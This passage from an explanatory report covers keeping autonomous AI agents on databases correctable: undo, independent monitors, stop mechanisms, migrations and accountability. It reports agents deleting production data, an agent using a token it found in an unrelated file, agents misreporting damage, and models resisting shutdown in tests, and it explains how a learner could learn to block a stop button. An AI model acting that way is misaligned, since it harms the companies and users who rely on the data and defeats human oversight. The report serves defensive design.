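Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent works on, which is often false on a live database. Suppose an agent wrongly reduces the recorded stock of a product from 50 to 40. A customer then buys one, which leaves 39. If the undo restores the old value, the database shows 50, which leaves out the sale. The correct figure is 49, which the shop would get by adding ten back. A compensating action like this can preserve other people's changes, whereas restoring a saved value is safe only if nothing has changed it since.

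*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that when several agents work at once, cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's. It proposes attaching the same transaction identifier to every change a task makes, in every system it touches. A coordinating program could then find all of a task's changes and reverse each one with a snapshot or a compensating action. The paper is a research proposal, and it leaves open when the coordinator should roll a task back and when it should let the agent repair the damage.

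### Who should trigger the undo?

Being able to undo a change helps only if someone notices that something has gone wrong, and the agent is a poor judge of that. Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (*Bespoke OLAP*, 2026) had agents write complete database engines, each designed for a fixed set of analytical queries. They found the agents "systematically unreliable" at recognising when a change had made things worse. After slowing an engine down, an agent would often build on the change instead of undoing it.

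They therefore gave the decision to a monitor that the agents couldn't control. After each change, a test program checks the engine's answers against those of DuckDB, an established database, and measures how long the queries take. If the engine is slower than the last accepted version, the monitor restores that version and tells the agent to try something else.

Wehrstein and colleagues say they learned this from building the system. STRATUS's results without undo also support it, since new attempts on top of a failed repair rarely worked. The deletions at Wisp and Replit, where the agents gave false accounts of the damage, support it too.

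In STRATUS, the decision to keep a repair is only partly independent of the agent that made it. The mitigation agent applies the rule itself, but the rule depends on alerts, the success of users' requests and the health of each component, not on the agent's opinion of its own work. A stricter design would have a separate program read those measurements and call the undo agent.

An outside monitor still needs something reliable to measure. *Bespoke OLAP* could compare every answer with DuckDB's, but a company repairing a live pipeline often has no second source of correct answers. Its monitor would catch a slow query or a failed service within minutes but might miss a faulty join for months. By then, the company can often only compensate for the error's effects.

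### What people report from real use

Laboratory results show how well undo works on tasks that researchers choose. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of what happens when people rely on undo in practice. The study covers 50 systems: 12 platforms for running long-lived agents, 26 coding harnesses and 12 research prototypes. A harness, such as Claude Code, is the program that runs a language model in a loop and carries out its commands.

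For each system, the study graded the evidence for eight recovery mechanisms, including resuming from a checkpoint, rolling back the agent's own changes, compensating for external effects, asking a person for approval and keeping logs. The lowest grade means the search found nothing, and the highest means an identifiable person described using the mechanism in a real run. Hapuarachchi fixed the search and grading rules before collecting any data. The evidence runs to 9 November 2026.

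The search found 128 cases of real use, all from the platforms and coding harnesses. The system fully recovered in 19, partly recovered in 54 and failed to recover in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other ten. Rollback led to a full recovery in one case out of 15. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in one case out of 27, with 13 partial recoveries and 13 failures. Some people could resume only after deleting leftover lock files by hand.

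Several of the failures happened because undo covered the wrong set of changes. In the coding tool Aider, a user who reversed a bad edit also lost their own unsaved work. In Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents working under it. A database rollback can also undo too much or too little.

Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 cases and no outright failures. A log can show a person what needs repair, though it doesn't restore anything itself. Human approval had seven full recoveries and nine failures in 22 cases. In one failure, a user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted their home folders.

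None of the 38 platforms and harnesses offered compensation, so none could run a saga for a payment that an agent had made. Only Langflow and Letta had anything similar, and both only clean up their own writes when a later step fails. Of the 12 research prototypes, six described compensation and three had tested it. One of the 12 was *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which Hapuarachchi co-wrote. As far as public evidence shows, this line of research had not yet reached the products people use.

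These numbers don't show that rollback fails 14 times out of 15. In 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, the public reports that people file when software goes wrong. Suppose people use an undo feature 10,000 times and it works 9,900 times. If users report 14 of the 100 failures and mention one of the successes, the public record shows one recovery in 15. A feature that worked only 1,000 times out of 10,000 could leave the same record.

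The study's counting method adds to the problem. It keeps one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so thousands of successful rollbacks in a popular harness could count no more than a single failure in an obscure one. Hapuarachchi says that the figures aren't failure rates and that people probably under-report successes.

Language models also did most of the grading. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra worked separately and agreed on 298 of the 400 grades for mechanisms. Other model runs settled the disagreements and checked the results. Hapuarachchi then reviewed every final label, but no second person did so independently. The study also deals mostly with coding tools, where the usual loss is a file. It is good evidence of how recovery goes wrong, but only weak evidence of how often that happens.

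### Actions to prevent

If an action can't be reversed, the only protection against a bad one is to stop it before it happens. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions a theory called Revisable by Design, which classifies each action as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. An idempotent action, such as setting a limit to eight, has the same effect however often the agent repeats it. Adding one to the limit is reversible but not idempotent.

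An agent should not be able to disclose confidential data outside the company on its own, whether by emailing it, publishing it or giving an outsider access. The company can withdraw access later, but it can't recover copies that people have already made. The agent can write the message, and a person or a separate program with a list of approved recipients can send it.

Permanently deleting the last copy of any data and destroying the key to an encrypted database belong in the same group. The company can often change these actions instead of forbidding them. For example, the agent's "delete" command can just move data to a place the agent can't reach, as in STRATUS, and a different account can empty that place later.

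Like backups, the snapshots, change log and monitor that make undo possible need to be kept where the agent can't alter them. In most tasks it has no reason to alter them, so removing the permission rarely interferes with its work.

Payments are harder to classify because recovering the money depends on who received it. A shop can usually correct a £20 overpayment to a regular supplier on the next invoice, but it may never recover £2,400 from a stranger. A sensible rule might let the agent pay small sums to accounts the shop has paid before and hold everything else for approval. The rule has to limit the daily total as well as each payment, since 500 payments of £20 come to £10,000.

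These limits need to cover an action's effects, whatever command produces them. If the shop's software automatically pays any invoice marked "approved", an agent can send money by changing one word in the invoice table. A rollback would restore the word, but the payment would already be at the bank. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments therefore shouldn't be able to write to the column that holds that word.

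## How can an autonomous data system be stopped safely?

Switching off the database would stop the shop's supplier agent, but the shop couldn't take orders without it. In most companies, the data service has to keep running after the agent stops. A fail-safe shutdown therefore stops the part that makes decisions and leaves the rest in a safe state, one in which the system can stay without further harm.

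An autonomous system is easiest to stop when the service it manages can run for a while without new decisions. DynamoDB could keep running on its existing addresses, so AWS left them in place and disabled the DNS automation. Operators have much less time when a database's disk will fill up unless an agent adds storage every few hours. Someone has to take over adding storage, or stopping the agent will itself cause an outage.

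### Choosing a safe state

If the current configuration works, operators can simply freeze it. Otherwise they have three main choices.

| Safe state | What it protects | What it breaks | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last configuration known to work | Reading and writing both continue | Little at first, but it doesn't repair wrong data and may not suit today's traffic | A bad setting or a faulty release |
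| Read-only service | Existing records, from any further change | Orders, payments, bookings and anything else that writes | Records that may be going wrong |
| Full stop | People who would act on wrong data, and anyone whose data is leaking | Everything that depends on the database | A leak, or answers that could hurt someone |

Restoring an old configuration can take time. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted Google's Gemini models for business customers. According to Google Cloud (2026), an automated alert reached engineers 17 minutes after the disruption began, and they restored the previous configuration and added capacity. The disruption still lasted 1 hour and 58 minutes, because the restored configuration had to spread and the servers had to recover. An old configuration may also no longer work. If an agent has since renamed a column, the older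 version of a program will look for a name that no longer exists.

The right choice depends on who uses the data. In a hospital, read-only service lets doctors look up a patient's allergies, although they have to write new prescriptions on paper. If an agent has mixed up the allergy records, reading them is dangerous, so a full stop is safer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) likewise suggests that a customer-support assistant might keep giving limited answers, while a safety-critical controller would halt.

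The same paper proposes recording the reduced mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. If the shop's database is read-only for a day, the sales report will show no new orders. Without a warning on the report, the agent that sets the advertising budget may conclude that demand has collapsed.

### Ways to stop the agent

Operators can put a gate, a small separate program, between an agent and its tools. When they close the gate, the agent may keep writing commands, but they have no effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists five things a gate could do besides pausing. The gate could pass the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, modify a command, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an earlier action. If a database is slow, deferring a large job until the evening may be enough.

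A gate is only one of several ways to stop an agent, and each has gaps.

| Mechanism | Who or what can trigger it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing new actions | The on-call engineer, the data's owner or a monitor | Commands already running, and tools the agent can reach by another route |
| Revoking credentials | An administrator, the security team or a monitor with that power | Connections already open, and other credentials the agent has found |
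| Permissions that expire unless renewed | A clock, when renewal stops | Anything the agent does before they expire |
| Limits on the rate of change | The database or the gate, when a count reaches the limit | One command with a very large effect |
| Automatic triggers | Monitoring software, which then uses one of the other mechanisms | Harm that no measurement shows |

Revocation is simple for a program to enforce. One example policy in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) is that the agent sends nothing further after the user revokes access. A program can apply that rule by checking the order of events, whereas a rule about personal data requires a judgement that may be wrong. But revocation can't recall messages the agent has already sent. In many databases, changing a password leaves existing connections open, so the administrator has to close those as well.

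Expiring permissions can stop an agent even if nobody notices a problem. Suppose a separate service renews an agent's permission every ten minutes, as long as monitoring appears to be working. If the monitoring fails, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day can take about 14 more before it has to stop. But a fault in the renewing service stops every agent that depends on it. EC2's server leases lapsed similarly during the DynamoDB outage. Expiry therefore suits agents but not services that customers need.

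A rate limit allows normal work and stops a runaway process. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of a daily cap on the total an agent may transfer to any one recipient, with the day measured by a clock the agent can't alter. A database might similarly block deletions beyond 1,000 rows an hour. The limit has to count rows rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole table.

Automatic triggers can tighten control in stages. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a scheme that narrows the range of permitted actions when a measurement crosses a hard limit. If the breaches persist, the system returns to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise actions before they take effect. The limits need careful tuning. A check that runs every minute and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 readings would stop the agent by mistake about 1.4 times a day. Waiting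 for three bad readings in a row would prevent most of these stops but delay a necessary one by two minutes.

None of these mechanisms should need the agent's cooperation. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points to security modules such as SELinux, which check each request a program makes to the operating system against fixed rules that the program can't influence. Many current guardrails for agents use a language model to judge text, which makes their decisions less predictable. A stop should rely on fixed rules, since the operating system can cut off an agent's network connection without any interpretation of what the agent is trying to do.

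The stop also needs its own credentials and its own route to the system. During the October 2025 outage, key internal tools at AWS didn't work until temporary fixes let some internal services reach DynamoDB again. A team whose stop button is a page on the company's internal website should check that the page works when the database is down. It makes sense to let anyone on call press the button, since a mistaken pause usually does little harm. Restarting the agent is best left to someone who has investigated the cause.

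### A simple controller in reserve

When a service can't go long without decisions, a simpler program can take over from the one that stopped. Engineers who build aircraft and industrial machinery call this the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a slow sorting program that engineers have proved works and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct.

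Sha's design lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether the items are in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and it usually arrives sooner than it would from the slow program alone.

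Most control systems can't easily check whether an answer is correct, so Simplex checks whether the system would stay within safe limits. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and sophisticated. Its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range where the secondary controller can still fly it safely.

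The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller still has time to act. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test for this. The module checks whether the system could leave its safe limits if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple controller then took over. If so, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The same test could protect a database's disk. Suppose the database needs at least 10 GB free, and an agent is rebuilding tables at up to 3 GB a minute. The simple controller takes four minutes to end the job cleanly, which can use another 12 GB. The decision module checks every five minutes. With 40 GB free, the agent may continue, because five more minutes and a four-minute stop would leave at least 13 GB. With 25 GB free, continuing until the next check and then stopping could take 27 GB, so the simple controller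 takes over at once and still leaves at least 13 GB. An alarm set at 10 GB would come too late, because the disk could fill up while the job was being stopped.

The simple controller can be very crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground and whose simple controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. In a database, the simple controller might restore a tested configuration and reject all changes to the tables. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, argues that the design can combine many kinds of algorithm, not just controllers of machines.

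Handing control back also needs care. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control only when the system is safe and stable. A module that returned control after one good reading might keep switching between the two controllers, much as AWS's load balancers kept removing healthy machines and putting them back.

Simplex guarantees safety only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three components share a computer, one crash can stop them all. *S3A* (2012) describes a version with the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip, where malicious software in the complex controller can't reach them. For a data system, the equivalent would be a separate server and cloud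 account.

Simplex also needs a measurable limit. Free disk space is easy to measure, but no decision module would have detected the shop's inflated revenue without an independent total to compare it with. Simplex can therefore keep a service running, but it does much less to keep the data correct.

### SOL: stopping agents on cloud servers

Microsoft researchers have tested a related design on the agents that manage cloud servers. These agents are small programs with narrow jobs, not language models. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports 77 of them in the company's Azure cloud and estimates that 27 could do better by learning from activity on the server. But an agent that learns the wrong thing can slow down customers' work.

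SOL splits each agent into two parts that run separately. The Model collects data, learns from it and makes predictions, each with an expiry time. The Actuator uses these predictions to change the server. If no fresh prediction arrives in time, the Actuator takes a safe default action.

The researchers built three agents this way. SmartOverclock speeds up processors when a customer's program would benefit, and its safe state is normal speed. SmartHarvest lends out idle processor cores, and in its safe state it returns them all. SmartMemory moves rarely used data to slower, cheaper memory, but leaves the data where it is when its predictions are late.

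Developers also have to write checks, which SOL uses to discard readings that can't be right and to test whether the Model's predictions are accurate. When the predictions are inaccurate, SOL sends the Actuator cautious defaults, while the Model keeps learning so that it can recover. Another check measures the effect on customers without relying on the Model. For example, SmartHarvest stops borrowing cores if customers are waiting too long for a processor.

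Wang and colleagues introduced faults deliberately, with and without the relevant safeguards.

| Agent | Fault | Result without the safeguard | Result with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings impossible | Performance down 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always chooses top speed for a program that gains nothing | Power use up 268% | Power use up 18% |
| SmartOverclock | Predictions 30 seconds late as work ends | Power use up 36% | Power use up 3% |
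| SmartHarvest | Model learns from misleading periods when every core is busy | Slowest responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| SmartMemory | Workload that changes too fast to learn | Memory target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

During the 30-second delay, the agent without a default action left an idle processor at high speed for the full 30 seconds. With a default action, the Actuator waited five seconds and then restored the normal speed. A check on customers isn't enough by itself. At one point in the SmartMemory test, that check alone took several minutes to correct a breach, whereas the check on the Model prevented the same breach.

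SOL also requires every agent to have a function called CleanUp, which stops the agent and restores the server to a clean state. An SRE can call it at any time, without knowing how the agent works and even if the agent has crashed or frozen. This is especially useful because SOL runs in the same process as the agent, so if that process freezes, the other safeguards could stop too. CleanUp is idempotent, so it is safe to call more than once.

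The fault tests are strong evidence that defaults and expiry times limit damage from the faults that the designers expected. But the researchers ran the tests on a single server, and none of the published ones called CleanUp. These agents are also easy to return to a safe state. A processor returns to normal speed almost immediately, whereas a database may be halfway through a change when someone stops it. Even among these agents, SmartMemory's CleanUp can bring data back to fast memory only until that memory is full.

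### Stopping a database migration halfway

Suppose the shop's agent is changing the order-number column in a table of 40 million orders to a type that allows longer numbers. It has copied 24 million rows when checkout slows down, and the on-call engineer decides to stop it. Whether stopping is safe depends largely on the tool the agent chose at the start.

In a database migration of this kind, a tool usually builds a ghost table, which is an empty copy of the original table with the new structure. It copies the rows into the ghost table in small batches, repeats any new changes there, and then swaps the two tables. GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016) describes the company's MySQL tool and the problems with earlier methods.

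Many older tools rely on triggers, small routines inside the database that repeat each change on the ghost table. An engineer can pause the copying but not the triggers, because without them the ghost table would miss new orders. At GitHub, the load from triggers sometimes brought down a busy server even while the copying was slowed. The triggers also competed for locks, which made tables or whole databases inaccessible. Stopping MySQL's built-in method was also risky, because it could cause a long rollback or damage the database's internal catalogue, though GitHub was describing MySQL as it was in 2016.

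GitHub's tool, gh-ost, instead reads new changes from the log that MySQL keeps for its standby copies, so pausing it stops both copying and updating. GitHub calls this a "true pause". The engineer can pause gh-ost with a command or by creating a particular file, and it can pause itself when the load passes a set limit. If there were 200 changes to orders a second during a two-hour pause, 1.44 million changes would build up in the log for gh-ost to apply later.

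#### Locks and half-copied rows

The half-copied rows do no harm, because the shop still uses the original table. The engineer can leave them in place or cancel the migration. Bytebase, a database tool that runs gh-ost, drops the temporary tables when a migration is cancelled and leaves the original untouched. According to Bytebase's documentation, writes to the original stop only during the final swap, typically for less than a second. If the swap has begun, letting it finish is better. To prevent a swap at an awkward moment, the engineer can configure gh-ost in advance to postpone it until someone gives permission.

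The agent may hold other locks. Suppose it has also started a single transaction that updates 300,000 customer records. If its connection is ended, the database reverses the unfinished transaction. That may take about as long as the work already done, and those records can stay locked in the meantime. If the update is correct and 95% complete, letting it finish may be quicker.

The agent and the migration tool, gh-ost, should have separate credentials. Otherwise, revoking the agent's access could also cut off gh-ost while the engineer still needs it.

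#### Queued jobs and sub-agents

The agent has also scheduled a midnight job that switches the warehouse's software to the longer order numbers. If the engineer stops only the agent, the job will still run, and the warehouse will send numbers that the orders table can't store. So the engineer also has to pause the job queue, then check whether each waiting job depends on the migration.

The main agent started a sub-agent to update the sales reports, and that sub-agent may also still be working. Tallam proposes that every sub-agent should hold only unexpired permissions that everyone above it in the chain also holds. The sub-agent's permission would then run out when the main agent's does. This works only if the system checks the whole chain before each action, and a sub-agent with a separate database password could bypass this check. Tallam tested the core program that makes these decisions,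 which takes a few microseconds each time, but not a complete system with working agents.

#### Handover and restart

The engineer now has to take over work that an agent planned. An engineer who rarely runs migrations by hand will need to know which table is live, how many rows gh-ost has copied, what is waiting in the queue, and which changes the agent has already made elsewhere. gh-ost can report its progress and settings on request. The engineer should get the rest from the database and the job queue, since an agent's summary may be wrong.

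If checkout recovers, the engineer can simply let gh-ost continue, provided the paused process is still running. If the process has ended, resuming depends on preparations made before the stop. According to GitHub's *Resuming Migrations*, gh-ost must have been saving checkpoints, and the database must still have its logs since the last one. If a shop keeps its logs for three days, a migration stopped for four days would have to start again. Percona's *Resume Your Failed pt-online-schema-change Job* says that tool can resume only if it has recorded its history from the beginning. Some migrations can't resume at all. ScyllaDB's migration tool, for example, must start from scratch when the data comes from MySQL, according to *Resume an Interrupted Migration Where it Left Off*.

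The agent should restart last, with read-only access. Its notes describe a migration in progress, but the engineer may have cancelled it. The agent needs to inspect the tables again and propose a new plan before it gets permission to change anything.

### Google's red button

On 12 June 2025, Google had to use a stop mechanism it had built in advance. Its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, describes a failure in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. (Ventrata's customers had trouble taking payments during the outage.)

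Google had added code for extra quota checks on 29 May, along with a "red button" to turn those checks off. It released the code one region at a time, but no policy then in use triggered the new checks, so the release didn't test them. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a person or automated process at Google inserted a policy with blank fields, which reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting worldwide.

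Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to deploy about 25 minutes after the outage began and was active everywhere within 40. That is fast for a global service, but the fault had spread in seconds. A stop at that speed would be too slow to prevent a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

The button put the system in a good safe state by turning off only the new checks, so Service Control could go back to approving requests. Smaller regions started to recover first, but us-central1, a large region in Iowa, took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

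Restarting Service Control overloaded us-central1 because many copies started at once and all needed to read the same database table. Suppose 6,000 copies start together and the table can handle 500 reads a second. The last copy waits 12 seconds. If each copy times out after five seconds and immediately retries, 3,500 repeat requests arrive while the table may still be processing the old ones. Engineers usually prevent this with randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Spread over a minute, the same 6,000 reads would average 100 a second.

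Service Control had no suitable backoff, so Google's engineers limited how quickly copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that this kind of weakness is hard to find by testing, because the system rarely runs in the state that would expose it. Operators who rely on being able to stop a system should therefore also rehearse restarting it, with a realistic number of programs.

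The outage also took down Google's public status page, which delayed the first report by about an hour. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Google promised to keep its monitoring and communications running when its main systems fail, and to copy such policy data gradually.

Google also decided that Service Control should "fail open", meaning it keeps serving requests if one of its checks breaks. Tallam recommends the opposite for agents, whose actions shouldn't go ahead unless every relevant check approves them. Both choices can be right in the same company. A customer's request to read a booking can usually go through without a quota check, but an agent's request to delete the bookings should wait for every relevant check.

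### When a learning system can learn from being stopped

A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) call this the big red button problem. In their example, a robot earns points for doing its task and loses the chance to earn more when someone presses the button. If it accidentally blocks the way to the button and earns more points than usual, it learns to block the way again, even if it doesn't understand what the button is for.

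A self-tuning database could do something similar. Suppose it earns 100 points on a normal day but only 60 when an engineer pauses it, and the engineer's alarm depends on a log of slow queries. If the tuner can change the logging settings, it may learn that turning off the log earns more points.

A learning system is safely interruptible if it gains nothing by avoiding or seeking a stop. Giving the tuner extra points for each pause achieves this only if they exactly match the points it loses by pausing, and that number changes from day to day. If a pause loses it 40 points, giving it 30 still leaves it 10 points better off avoiding the pause, while giving it 50 leaves it 10 points better off pausing, so it may learn to set off the alarm. Hiding the button doesn't solve the problem, because the system can learn which actions lead to longer runs without detecting the button.

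Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that engineers can make this kind of trial-and-error learning, called reinforcement learning, safely interruptible. As Riedl and Harrison describe the method, it prevents rewards that follow an interruption from changing the value the system gives to its earlier actions. The method depends on adjusting one parameter slowly enough, and engineers have to find the right pace by experiment.

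Riedl and Harrison propose switching the system into a simulation when someone presses the button, so it keeps earning points there while a person controls the real machine. They tested this only in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. For a database, the simulation would have to match the real workload closely, because a noticeably easier one would reward the tuner for being interrupted.

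The problem arises only if the system is still learning when people interrupt it. In the grid world, an agent that was first interrupted after training didn't disable the button, although its score fell from 9,967 to 5,655. Most language-model agents don't learn from each session, but the problem could return if a developer later trains a model on records that include sessions people stopped. Some language models have also resisted shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the stop mechanism where an agent can't change it.

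## Who answers for the damage?

After engineers stop an agent and restore the service, someone has to explain what happened and someone, who may be a different person, has to bear the losses. Sometimes the person who could have prevented the damage does neither.

### The parties to one deletion

At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the production database using a token it had found in an unrelated file. At least five parties had some control over the conditions that made this possible.

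| Party | What it controlled | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| The person who gave the task | The wording of the task, the workspace and whether anyone watched | That agents sometimes go beyond their task, as the Replit case had shown |
| PocketOS, the employer | Where it kept its tokens, how it separated staging from production, and its own backups | That an agent able to read a file could use a token stored there |
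| Cursor's maker | Which commands the agent could run without asking | That the agent sometimes ignored instructions, which a user had reported in December 2025 |
| Anthropic, the model's maker | The model's training and the guidance it gave developers | That its models sometimes delete data, though not what was in PocketOS's files |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What each token permitted and how quickly a deletion took effect | That customers delete volumes by mistake, since it already delayed deletions made from its dashboard |

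The car rental companies and their drivers controlled none of this, but they bore much of the harm.

All five parties could foresee that an agent might delete something important, though not this exact sequence of events. Several could have prevented the loss on their own, so each can argue that another should have acted. One way to choose between them is to ask who could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost, a test that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970. Railway could have extended its existing delay at little cost, which would have protected every customer. But PocketOS was best placed to know that its agent could read a powerful token. Under this test, both companies bear some responsibility.

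### Can responsibility disappear?

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what the machine did. A learning machine keeps changing after release, so eventually neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine instead.

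Matthias's argument is weaker if responsibility doesn't require predicting the particular act. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but is still at fault for leaving the gate open. PocketOS and Railway didn't need to predict the agent's reasoning either, because the token's permissions determined the worst the agent could do. The responsibility gap he describes is more plausible for silent errors. The online shop couldn't have learned from a list of permissions that its agent would count 200 orders twice.

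Even when a responsible person exists, the agent has nothing at stake. An engineer tempted to switch off a failing check may hold back because doing it could end their career. An agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people and companies around it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. The threat of a lawsuit affects what the agent does only if the company responds beforehand, for example with narrower permissions or independent review. DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, only the companies that build and use it, but argues that making companies pay after a failure doesn't show what would have prevented it.

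Another danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had given misleading readings. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of an agent's requests a day could easily be blamed in the same way.

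Companies can reduce both problems by naming an owner before the agent acts. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes agents that look for failures in the recommendations on two streaming platforms and propose changes to the code. The agents can read production data but not alter it, and they write code only in an isolated copy. An engineer reviews each proposal, and a named person owns every change that ships.

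This arrangement is fair because the owner has real power. Each finding comes with the viewing sessions behind it, so the owner can check the evidence, and rejecting a proposal counts as a normal outcome. Rejection is often sensible. When the researchers tested two plausible fixes for one platform's most common fault, neither improved the recommendations for the affected sessions. The arrangement would be much less fair if the owner had to sign 2,000 changes a day, or if the agent could change production before anyone saw the proposal.

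### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the following February that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. Four unnamed sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the newspaper, reports that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

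Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said no customer had asked about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

The newspaper also described a second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore disputed where the event took place, but did not settle what part the assistant played.

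The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Amazon didn't deny in its public reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times included the company's explanation about permissions. The permissions made the deletion possible, and it happened because the agent chose to do it. "User error" also suggests that one engineer was at fault. If the newspaper is right that agents inherited their users' permissions, that was the company's decision, and the engineer was partly a moral crumple zone.

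AWS afterwards began requiring peer review for production access. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the claim of user error, but a second reviewer can also catch human mistakes, so the rule isn't an admission that the agent was at fault. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week. One locked shoppers out of the checkout for about six hours. Amazon attributed it at the time to a software deployment (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one incident involved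 an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that are harder to reconcile with this. The Financial Times saw an early version of one document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without that reference. In documents obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon has confirmed only one new approval rule, the one at AWS.

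### What an audit trail should record

Outsiders can't settle the Kiro dispute because they can't see the records. They would need to know who gave the role its permissions, what the engineer asked for, and whether Kiro requested approval before the deletion. Answering such questions requires an audit trail with at least six fields. The last column shows how they apply to PocketOS.

| Field | What to record | Example from PocketOS |
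|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A unique identifier for the run, with the program, model and version | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, and a run number |
| Delegated authority | Who started the run, for what task, and with which permissions | A staging task; a token created to manage web domains |
| Inputs | What the agent read before it acted | The credential error and the file that held the token |
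| Action | The exact command, its target and the time | A request to delete the production volume |
| Approval | Who approved the action and what they saw, or the rule that made approval unnecessary | No confirmation step at Railway |
| Result | What changed, according to the system that changed it | Volume deleted and ordinary backups unavailable |

Agents need their own identities because a database log normally records only the account that sent a command. If an agent uses an engineer's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted a table. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, lets a token name both a person and the program acting for them. The log can then show, for example, that agent run 4127 acted for a particular engineer. A sub-agent also needs its own identity and a link to the run that started it.

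The gate, the database or the cloud provider should write the log entries, since an agent could omit or misdescribe its own actions. Writing one entry before the command runs and another afterwards helps, because if the second is missing, investigators know the action may have stopped halfway.

Many existing logs record tool calls, timestamps and errors but leave out who delegated the work and how anyone supervised it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are inadequate for high-risk work, where many failures come from confused roles or poor supervision. In the PocketOS case, for example, a list of tool calls would have shown the deletion, but not that the company had created the token for a different purpose.

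Someone also has to read the records and understand them. Manheim and Homewood note that auditing a log works only if the auditor can identify what happened. DeBardeleben recommends reviewing long sequences of actions as well as single ones, because an agent's authority can grow through small changes that each look reasonable.

Recording inputs is risky because they may include passwords or customers' details. A company can keep the inputs in a separate, restricted store and put only a reference and a digital fingerprint in the audit trail. It can then delete a customer's details without altering the trail.

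### How chained hashes expose later edits

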